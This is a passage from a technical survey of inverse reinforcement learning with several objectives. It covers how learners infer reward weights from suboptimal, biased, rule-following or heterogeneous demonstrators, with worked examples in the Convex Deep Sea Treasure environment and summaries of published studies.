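where the first term adds up the differences between the two lists. The mixture matters because several people with different faults may come close to optimal behaviour on average, even if none of them does so individually.

The second bound requires the demonstrators to collectively rule out every reward under which the optimal policy has a loss above some δ. None of them has to be close to optimal. For each such wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator and a comparison reward that meet three conditions: the optimal policy remains optimal under the comparison reward, the demonstrator's loss under it is within δ of their declared level, and changing from it to the wrong reward favours the optimal policy over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds the declared level, which rules that reward out. If this holds for all such rewards, the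 gap is at most δ.

The two submarine trips work this way. At a weight of 0.143, the first person's loss is exactly 2, so any higher weight exceeds that person's limit. At 0.111, the second person's loss is exactly 2, so any lower weight exceeds the second person's limit. The gap is zero even though both people wasted steps and went to the wrong treasure. For any positive δ, a finite number of demonstrators is enough if suitable ones exist.

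### Comparison with methods that fit one reward

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues compare their approach with two standard methods that fit a single reward to everyone's data. They prove that the error of both standard methods can stay constant even when the first bound for their own approach is arbitrarily close to zero.

The maximum-entropy method uses the noisy-expert model with a separate precision for each demonstrator, based on their declared error. In the paper's example, one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions, and many bad ones always take the worse. The bad ones have a declared error of 1, the highest possible, so they don't constrain the feasible set, but the maximum-entropy method still counts each as weak evidence for the worse action. Even if the good demonstrator gets ten times the precision of each bad one, 27 bad ones are enough to make the method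 rate the worse action higher by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example relies on demonstrators who consistently choose the worse action, which the noisy-expert model treats as unlikely.

The ranking method learns from comparisons of which demonstrator is better. In this example, the best demonstrator always takes the first of three actions, two middling ones mostly take the second, and the worst takes the third. The method receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the worst. In two of the three, the better demonstrator mostly takes the second action, so the method assigns all the reward to that action and gives the optimal policy the largest possible loss, 1.

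This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the method's input left out the two comparisons that rank the best demonstrator above the middling ones. If the middling demonstrators rarely take the first action, adding those comparisons would move all the reward to that action by the same formula. The counterexample shows what can happen with incomplete rankings, which are common when people are good at different things.

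The first experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it were not there. In one case, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knows them all. In the other, each knows a different single portal. The learner sees 100 runs from each. The table shows the loss that the learned reward assigns to the optimal policy, averaged over 20 random maps.

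| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, 20 people who each know a single shortcut together provide nearly all the information about the best routes. However, a reward that was the same everywhere would score zero on this measure, which is the best possible score. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues guard against such rewards by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. They don't report how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs under the true reward.

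In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution is a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. With the feasible-set method, the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

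Part of this advantage may come from the baseline. For these problems, the baseline solution replaces every tool with "unknown", so comparing the demonstrations with it identifies the calls the demonstrators got right. The maximum-entropy method did not have this example of what to avoid. The result shows that partial experts can be useful together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the declared error levels.

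Setting those levels is the main practical difficulty. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose levels and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. In the submarine example, if both declared errors are 3 instead of 2, the remaining weights run from 0.076 to 0.184, a range more than three times as wide. If both are 1.5, no weights remain, which at least shows that something is wrong. If both are 1.9, the range is 0.122 to 0.129, which excludes the true weight of 0.13 because the first person's actual loss is 1.91. This error is harder to notice because the narrow range looks like an excellent answer.

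## What follows when the expert's errors are modelled wrongly

An expert's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and the learner sees only the behaviour. Suppose an expert in Convex Deep Sea Treasure moves the submarine 17 steps and brings back the treasure worth 122. Several kinds of expert might make this trip, each with a different range of weights.

| Expert who fetches 122 | Compatible treasure weights |
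|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.33–0.50 |
| Thinks the treasure worth 124 is three steps further on, when it is two | 0.33–0.60 |
| Values every reward 0.5% less for each step of delay | 0.42–0.72 |
| Does not know about the treasure worth 124 | 0.33–1 |
| Always goes there out of habit | 0–1 |

If the learner assumes that the expert makes no mistakes, it rules out a weight of 0.55, even though that weight fits all the other rows. Researchers agree that experts make mistakes but disagree about how accurately a learner must model them to make reliable inferences.

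### Goals, errors and simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the most pessimistic argument. A "planner" in their paper is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's skill and biases. They assume the learner already knows the person's complete policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π. Every possible reward fits, because some planner produces π whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments need not help, although it does help when the expert is perfect.

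A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. They find three very simple explanations of any behaviour, all of them absurd:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person values each action they take for its own sake and always picks the most valued one.
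- The person hates each action they take and always picks the most hated one.

Each of these explanations needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer, since it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

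Their argument about reversed rewards does not need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any sensible explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether people like or hate the things they pursue.

Knowing the objectives rules out most of these cases, since the weights can be neither all zero nor negative, and no weighted sum of steps and treasure rewards the submarine for whichever moves it happens to make. It does not rule out an expert who acts out of habit, whose behaviour is consistent with any weights. Preferring simpler explanations would only favour weights that are short to write down, such as 0.5.

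Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few minimal ones would let a learner infer the rest from data. Another approach is to learn people's biases from data in a separate step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that a 2019 study by Rohin Shah and others tried this and ran into significant practical difficulties.

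### Which errors the standard models tolerate

One modest assumption is that people choose the best action more often than any other. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) show how far this assumption suffices for inferring a reward, as part of a more general analysis. They consider learners that have unlimited data and model the expert as always optimal, as the noisy expert, or as the maximum-entropy expert, who receives a bonus for varying their actions. They then ask how the real expert can differ from the model such that the inferred reward still passes one of two tests. The lenient test requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the strict test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

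| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Noisy expert | Any that leave the best actions the most likely in every state | A wrong precision β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong size of bonus |

The modest assumption that the expert chooses the best action more often than any other is therefore enough for a learner with the noisy-expert model to find the best policies, provided the expert also tries every action occasionally. For example, the expert could choose the best action 40% of the time and divide the rest among three worse actions in any way that keeps each below 40%. The learner can get the whole ranking right only if the expert's mistakes follow the exponential formula. The modest assumption fails when a bias makes a worse action the most common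 one. For example, an expert with a treasure weight of 0.55 who thinks the furthest treasure is three steps beyond 122 usually stops too early.

When the objectives are known, a learner can tolerate a wrong β only if it fits weights with no fixed sum to several different choices, then rescales them to sum to one. If the sum is fixed in advance, a wrong β can distort the weights, as it did for the expert choosing between the treasures worth 122 and 124. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts who are slightly mistaken about the task's objective. For such experts, its guarantees include an extra error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

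### How a small error can become a large one

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way, where the stop works like a loan. Suppose that stopping brings 900 units of reward and moving on costs 1,000 units one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the repayment is worth exactly 900 units now, so the loan is a case of potential shaping and we cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the expert's reward includes it.

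At a discount factor of 0.91 the repayment is worth 910, so taking the loan loses 10 units. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.91 will infer the same reward whether or not the loan exists, because the demonstrations are the same. Under the learner's discount factor, the two possible true rewards differ by 10 units, or by 1,000 if the loan is a hundred times larger, so the learner must be badly wrong about at least one of them. The problem remains even if the two discount factors are closer together, because a larger loan can make up for a smaller difference.

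Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale where 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Nearly unrelated rewards score about 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no learner using one of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

A wrong model of the environment can also hide a large difference between rewards. Suppose the expert moves on a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right is equally likely to lead straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 unit for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left. An attempt to go right earns an average of 1 unit under either reward, so the expert tries to go right in both cases. A learner that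 believes nobody slips would think the second reward favours going left.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour can be just as harmful. Someone who cares very slightly about a goal acts almost at random, as does someone who slightly prefers its opposite, so a tiny error in measuring their behaviour could reverse the inferred goal. Requiring every reward to have the same overall size does not prevent this, because most of that size could come from something like the loan, which has no effect on behaviour.

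These are worst-case results, so a single unlucky reward can make a model fail. Skalse and Abate point out that limiting the possible rewards may remove some of the bad cases. In the treasure environment, the known objectives limit the rewards because the learner cannot add a loan that is not on the list. The weight at which the expert switches from 122 to 124 changes gradually with discounting. It is 0.5 without discounting, 0.53 with a discount factor of 0.999 and 0.72 with 0.995. Assuming no discounting when the true factor is 0.999 would therefore cause only a small error. Large errors become possible again if a listed objective nearly cancels itself out over time, as a loan and its repayment would if the designers recorded both under "money".

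### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too begin with a negative result, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct an expert who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose reward the learner gets very wrong. They consider this case unlikely in practice, because the construction changes the expert's behaviour only around the exact actions demonstrated.

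They then prove a bound for better-behaved experts. If θ is the list of true reward parameters, such as the weights, and θ̂ is the learner's estimate, then

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the real behaviour, averaged over the states the expert visits. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.) The left side is a squared error, so reducing D to a quarter only halves the guaranteed error in the weights.

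The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the real expert and the learner's model must satisfy. Roughly, it requires that if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. The condition can fail even in ordinary tasks, such as a simple navigation problem given by Hong and colleagues.

Skalse and Abate object that the condition is mostly unexamined and that the numerical distance between two rewards is a poor measure of their difference. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but favour opposite policies. The objection about distance is weaker when the learner is inferring weights in fixed units. Let V* be the return vector of the best policy under the true weights w, and V̂ that of the policy trained on the inferred weights ŵ. Since V̂ scores at least as well as V* under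 ŵ, the utility loss satisfies

w·(V* − V̂) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(V* − V̂) ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ ‖V* − V̂‖.

A small error in the weights can therefore cause only a small utility loss, as long as the returns are not very large.

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on simulated experts in three grid environments, each with a distant goal, a nearer but less valuable stopping point, and patches of lava. Some experts underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the model of the expert. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander with experts who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning and notes that earlier work on modelling suboptimal human behaviour generally assumed a fixed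 policy.

They also collected Lunar Lander runs from ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a single policy to imitate all ten and used it as the true expert. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad using models of the expert that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy itself. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the more accurate the inferred position. This is useful evidence about real mistakes, but the researchers chose the landing pad, so the experiment did not test whether a learner could infer what the participants themselves wanted. The learner also had to infer only one number, and a trade-off between several objectives would be harder to infer.

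### Options the expert did not have

The expert in the opening table who does not know about the treasure worth 124 reveals only that their weight is above 0.33. A learner that assumes this expert considered and rejected that treasure will also infer an upper limit of 0.5. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs would conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

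Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid environments with lava and a goal. The expert chose the best route from one list while the learner assumed the expert was choosing from a different one. The table shows how much worse the learner performed than it would have with the correct list, averaged over 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

| Was the best route on the expert's list? | Learner's list | Average loss |
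|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some routes missing, others added | 2.06 |

If the expert would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one, as in the top two results. Freedman and colleagues prove that such mistakes cancel out on average when each list is equally likely to be the expert's. A mistake can help by making the learner more confident in a reward that happens to be right.

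The average loss of 2.06 is due to a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. Large losses can occur when the expert's choice is the worst route on the learner's list. In one example, an expert with two bad options takes the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the learner's list is shorter and has less lava, so the learner infers that the expert prefers longer routes with more lava.

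The lists in these trials were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. People may assume that a route must end at the goal, while the learner treats the goal as one source of reward among others. In this test the expert ignored a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and the learner lost 0.67 as a result. They suggest having the learner assume a long list of options, because this makes the disastrous case less likely. A long list can still mislead the learner about the submarine expert, who may have a weight of 0.9 and not know where the best treasure is.

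Some newer work tries to identify what experts notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a method for inferring attentional biases from behaviour. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the opposite case, where the expert saw something that the record omits. A treatment may look like a mistake in the medical records but have been sensible given what the doctor could see. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. Large changes would suggest that missing information is a poor explanation of the apparent mistakes.

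### What a known bias reveals

A learner that models an expert's bias correctly can learn more from the biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour. If the learner knows that an expert values rewards 0.5% less for each step of delay, a trip to the treasure worth 124 implies a treasure weight of at least 0.72 instead of 0.5. The bound is higher because an impatient expert must value treasure more for the last two steps to be worthwhile.

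Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how biases affect reward inference, using simulated people in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and overconfidence in their control over events. For every bias except one based on how people perceive gains and losses, at least one strength of the bias made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. This required the learner to know the type and strength of the bias.

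In a driving simulator, Chan and colleagues gave drivers one of four rewards with different weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, whatever their reward, so their behaviour provided almost no information about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. Their behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the reward.

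When the learner treated biased people as noisy experts, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they do not see a larger one further away, and the learner then concludes that the person values the two almost equally. In many cases the learner still did better than with the noisy-expert model if it knew the type of bias but not its strength, and it also did better when it used the wrong model of short-sightedness.

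Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that their behaviour reveals more about their preferences. This might work in a driving simulator but would be unwise on a real road. All their evidence comes from simulations. They explain that studying real people is difficult because researchers would have to know a participant's true reward to check the learner's answer, and any method of finding that reward depends on assumptions about how the participant acts or answers questions.

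### Drivers who prefer a more careful car

Researchers can instead ask people how much they like the behaviour that a learner would copy from them. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers to rate four driving styles on each of four tasks. The styles were the student's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers disguised the student's own style by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

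On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. The difference was statistically significant across the four tasks combined, but on only two of them individually. On another task, people tended to prefer a more aggressive style. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. The overall test also treated about 60 ratings from the same 15 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

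Participants also had trouble recognising their own driving. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% picked the wrong style as theirs. How defensively they thought they drove correlated only weakly with how defensively they actually drove (0.40), but strongly with how defensively they wanted the car to drive (0.86). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive.

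This gap has two possible explanations. The participants may have driven more aggressively than they meant to, in which case a better model of their errors would recover the weights they wanted. Or they may have had different preferences as drivers and as passengers, perhaps because being in control makes risk more acceptable. In that case, even a learner that inferred the driver's weights perfectly would produce a car the same person would not want to ride in.

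## Experts who do not apply one fixed set of weights

People who want a car that drives more carefully than they do may have one set of weights as drivers and another as passengers. A weighted sum assumes that an expert trades objectives at the same rate everywhere. Some demonstrations contradict this, such as the trip to the treasure worth 50 on the original map, which fits no set of weights. Other experts don't use a weighted sum but still produce demonstrations that fit one, so the learner returns weights with no sign that the assumption is wrong.

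### Strict priorities

Some people have lexicographic preferences. They rank their objectives, compare options on the most important one, and look at the next only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second.

Suppose an expert in Convex Deep Sea Treasure always wants the most treasure and considers time only when two treasures are equal. This expert fetches the treasure worth 124, which is consistent with any treasure weight from 0.5 to 1. For one more unit of treasure, a learner that settles on 0.75 will take up to three more steps and one that settles on 0.99 will take up to 99, while the expert would take even a thousand. For any learned weight below 1, the learner and the expert will therefore choose different treasures on a large enough map.

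Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer priorities of this kind from choices between pairs of options. People ignore small differences, so the model gives each objective i a tolerance εᵢ. The probability that the expert finds A clearly better than B on that objective is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ))),

where rᵢ is the reward for the objective and αᵢ measures how consistent the expert is. The expert prefers A if it is clearly better on the first objective, or if the two options are about level there and A is clearly better on the second. With one objective and no tolerance, this is the logistic choice model. The method learns the rewards, their order and the tolerances together.

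Tolerances can produce choices that no weights could explain. Suppose the expert ignores differences of ten units of treasure or less and then prefers the shorter trip. The expert prefers a trip that collects 116 units to one that collects 124, because the eight-unit difference is ignored and the trip is five steps shorter. For the same reason, the expert prefers 112 to 116. But the expert prefers 124 to 112, because a difference of 12 units is too large to ignore. A weighted sum gives each trip a single score, so it cannot produce a cycle of preferences like this. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar example to show that one reward cannot always replace two ordered ones.

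A method that infers rewards ranked by priority was tested on simulated cancer patients, for whom treatment shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated experts first want the average count to be at least five, and only then want the tumour to be small. After 1,000 comparisons, the method predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly, slightly more than the 89.1% for a method that fits a single reward. The experts preferred the treatment policy trained on the ranked rewards to the one trained on the single reward 69% of the time, but the error bars were 15 percentage points, so the improvement in treatment is uncertain.

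Hüyük and colleagues also studied real decisions about who receives a donated liver in the United States, using 2019 records of 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. The two objectives were need, based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the extra days of life the organ would provide. The single reward gives 0.0137 for each day of need and 0.0086 for each day of benefit, so about 104 extra days of benefit can make up for a 65-day difference in need. In the ordered version, need comes first, and almost no benefit can outweigh a difference of more than 65 days.

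This matches how the system works: the transplant network offers each organ according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may then decline it to wait for one that would help their patient more. The inferred priority may therefore reflect the order of these two steps rather than anyone's values. If a hospital changed the procedure, the same clinicians might appear to have different preferences.

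### Rules and very large weights

An expert who never breaks a rule looks like one who gives breaking it a very large weight. Suppose an expert avoids a protected reef and otherwise has a treasure weight of 0.15. Weights of 0.99 on entering the reef, 0.0085 on time and 0.0015 on treasure lead to the same trips. An expert with these weights would enter the reef once for more than 660 units of treasure, while someone following a rule would refuse any amount. If no available treasure is that large, the demonstrations cannot be used to tell the two apart. Under the noisy-expert model, a larger penalty always makes perfect obedience more likely, so the data put no upper limit on the penalty.

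Shah and colleagues keep the two apart by giving any run that enters a forbidden square a probability of zero. The remaining runs follow the noisy-expert model with one of several sets of private weights. The learner does not know which expert produced which run, so it alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each run came from each type of expert.
2. Adjust each type's weights to fit its likely runs, then look for forbidden squares among those that nobody visited.

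Forbidding a square removes every route through it, which makes the observed routes more probable. If ten routes are equally attractive and four of them cross the square, forbidding it raises the probability of each remaining route from 1/10 to 1/6, so the natural logarithm of the probability rises by 0.51 per run. If only one route in 100 crosses the square, the gain is 0.01. The learner keeps forbidding squares until the gain falls below a threshold, which was 0.05 in one experiment.

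The test used 20 runs on a small grid with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Half came from an expert who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If the learner labels each square as forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means about one wrong label in 37. Some of the wrong labels were on ordinary squares that neither expert visited.

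Separating the experts' weights is meant to make shared rules easier to spot, but it contributed little to this result. When Shah and colleagues fitted all the runs with one set of weights, the average error over 50 trials was 0.0267. With two sets it was 0.0233, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between trials. Most of the advantage over the earlier methods must therefore come from something else. The simulated experts could not enter water and also had negative weights on it, so the test does not show whether the method can distinguish a rule from a shared dislike.

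The method requires the designer to choose the number of expert types in advance. It also handles only absolute rules, so it does not cover a speed limit that drivers occasionally break, which is neither an absolute rule nor an ordinary preference.

### Weights that change with circumstances

Suppose an expert fetches the treasure worth 122 in the morning and the one worth 78 in the evening. The morning trips imply a treasure weight between 0.333 and 0.5, and the evening trips imply one between 0.091 and 0.111. A learner that assumes constant weights has to treat some of the trips as mistakes. If the battery runs low by evening, the expert may care more about time then, or may have constant weights on three objectives, including the risk of being stranded. Weights that seem to change can therefore be a sign that the list of objectives is incomplete.

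*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the same problem for chatbots. A user needs different responses when idly exploring a topic and when making an important decision, and a system has to distinguish lasting preferences from passing noise.

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as a hidden quantity that an agent must keep estimating. In its method, Dynamic Preference Inference, the agent estimates from its own recent experience which weights it should use, with no human expert to watch.

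At each step, a network takes the last three states as input, including the time and energy remaining, and outputs a probability distribution over weights. The agent draws eight sets of weights from this distribution, predicts the return vector it would get under each, and acts on the set with the highest weighted score. Training raises the probability of weights that give a high score to the returns the agent is getting. A penalty pulls the distribution towards roughly equal weights, and two other terms stabilize the estimates.

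Cao, Quan and colleagues intend these weights to favour objectives that are currently attainable. That may help an agent act, but the weights would be a poor estimate of what an expert wants. For example, a trip that brings back 92 units of treasure in nine steps scores 92w − 9(1 − w), where w is the weight on treasure. This score is highest when w is 1, so without the penalty the method would move its estimate towards 1, even though the expert who made the trip had a weight of 0.15.

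The two main test environments were Queue and Maze. In Queue, the agent waits for food or cuts in line, and the queue may suddenly grow or the agent's energy may drop. In Maze, the agent has to reach a goal while the deadline shortens, hazards appear or movement starts to use more energy. The table shows the agent's average return, calculated with a fixed formula, and how often it completed the task.

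| Agent | Queue: return | Queue: success | Maze: return | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Hand-written weights for each event | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 0% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Trained only on the return formula | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0% |
| Trained only on success | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
| Told about events, with detailed rules for changing weights | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

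Dynamic Preference Inference did much better than the first two agents and was the only agent without extra information to do reasonably well on both measures. But the agent trained only on success completed both tasks slightly more often, even though its reward never changed. An agent with one constant goal can therefore cope with changing circumstances. Someone who described its behaviour in terms of time, energy and fairness might think its priorities were shifting, so a change in behaviour alone does not prove that an expert's preferences changed.

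### Several people fitted as one

Pooling different people's decisions can produce weights that describe none of them. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example with two costs that everyone wants to keep low. The options form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2), where each pair gives the first and second costs and a negative cost is a gain.

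Half of the people choose points on the edge from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 1.2), all beyond its midpoint from (0, 0). On this edge, lowering the first cost by 0.1 raises the second by 0.6, so they must give the first cost six times the weight of the second. The other half choose the mirror image of these points and have the reversed weights.

An analyst who assumes that all of them share one set of weights treats the differences as noise and looks for the single point closest to all the decisions. That point is the average, (0.375, 0.375), which lies inside the triangle. An interior point is optimal only if the weights are (0, 0), so the analyst would conclude that nobody cares about either cost. If the analyst requires a point on the boundary, the closest is (0.5, 0.5), on the edge furthest from what anyone wants. The weights that make it optimal are (−1, −1), so the analyst would conclude that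 people want both costs to be as high as possible.

Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one rules out both answers but does not solve the problem. The best fit then puts a weight of 6/7 on either the first cost or the second. Either choice describes half of the people correctly and reverses the preferences of the other half.

The noisy-expert model can fail in the same way in the treasure environment. Suppose one expert always fetches 34 units of treasure in three steps and another always fetches 122 in 17. If they make equally many trips, they average 78 units in ten steps. Choosing among the ten direct trips at random would average 82.3 units in 9.6 steps, so the experts' combined averages are worse than chance on both objectives. Matching those averages requires coefficients of about −0.035 for each unit of treasure and +0.24 for each step, which would mean that the experts prefer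 less treasure and longer trips. If the coefficients cannot have the wrong sign, the best fit is a precision of zero, which would mean that the experts choose at random.

Dong and Zeng instead allow each decision to have its own weights. They spread sample sets of weights evenly over the possible range, calculate the best decision for each set, and match every observed decision to the closest calculated one. The number of observed decisions matched to each set of weights gives an estimate of how preferences vary across the population. When the objectives or limits are also partly unknown, the method alternates between matching decisions and improving its estimate of the unknown parts, as K-means alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres.

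The test used simulated investors who balance return against risk in eight real stocks. The investors' weights on return had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The method also had to learn the expected returns of five of the stocks. From 10,000 portfolios, it estimated a mean of 0.501 and a standard deviation of 0.101 for the weights.

This accuracy depends on different weights leading to different decisions. Dong and Zeng assume this when they prove that the inferred weights approach the true ones. In another test, many weights near the ends of the range led to almost the same decision, and the estimated distribution was wrong there. In the treasure environment, the method would correctly separate the two experts but could not determine where each expert's weight lies within its interval.

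When the objectives are also unknown, different weights can explain the same decisions. Dong and Zeng construct two pairs of objectives that have the same Pareto-optimal decisions. A decision that implies a weight of 0.5 on the first objective in one pair implies 0.6 in the other, and no amount of data on such decisions would show which weight is right.

### When the learner cannot see who is answering

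Companies that train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers usually pool the comparisons too. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the comparisons but that the learner cannot see, such as who made them or which objective that person had in mind. They prove that fitting one logistic choice model to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

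This can differ from ranking by average utility. Suppose experts can stop at the treasure worth 124 or go four steps further to the one worth 125. Sixty percent of them have a treasure weight of 0.75 and would lose 0.25 in utility by going on, while the other 40% have a weight of 0.95 and would gain 0.75. If everyone's utility counts equally, going on is better by 0.15 on average. But a model trained on their comparisons ranks stopping higher, because most of them prefer to stop. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns not to mention grants for poor students because most of its users are rich. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

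Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each option. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the option or are judging it by different objectives. They tested this on a public dataset in which some people had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they pooled the two.

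They also checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. A standard model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that ranked answers by the low end of their score distributions. The second model was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The method shows that the objectives conflict but, unlike Dong and Zeng's, does not estimate the weights people give them.

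Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, also let the distribution of weights depend on circumstances. Their example is a ride-hailing company whose drivers do not always take the suggested route. The learner receives features of each road and the share of drivers who use it, and learns a distribution of how strongly drivers want to avoid each road. The company can then assign drivers while allowing for the routes they might take.

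In simulations, this reduced the average squared error in predicted trip costs by a factor of 2.4 to 114, compared with a plan that used the drivers' true average preferences but ignored their variation. Even a perfect estimate of the average may therefore be inadequate for planning. However, the learner receives only shares of drivers, so it cannot tell whether drivers consistently disagree about a road or each driver sometimes changes their mind.

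### The case for keeping the weighted sum

A weighted sum can still approximate an expert's utility well over a limited range of returns. If the utility changes smoothly with the returns, then for small changes it behaves like a weighted sum, with each objective's weight proportional to how much one more unit of it is worth at that point.

Suppose an expert's utility is 18 times the natural logarithm of the treasure, minus the number of steps. This expert values each extra unit of treasure less as the total grows. The expert's best trip in Convex Deep Sea Treasure collects 92 units, at which point another unit is worth 18/92, or about 0.196 steps. The local treasure weight is 0.196/1.196, or 0.164, which lies in the usual interval of weights for that treasure. On a map with treasures worth around 920, the expert would want about 51 more units for each extra step, but a learner using the weight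 of 0.164 would accept about five.

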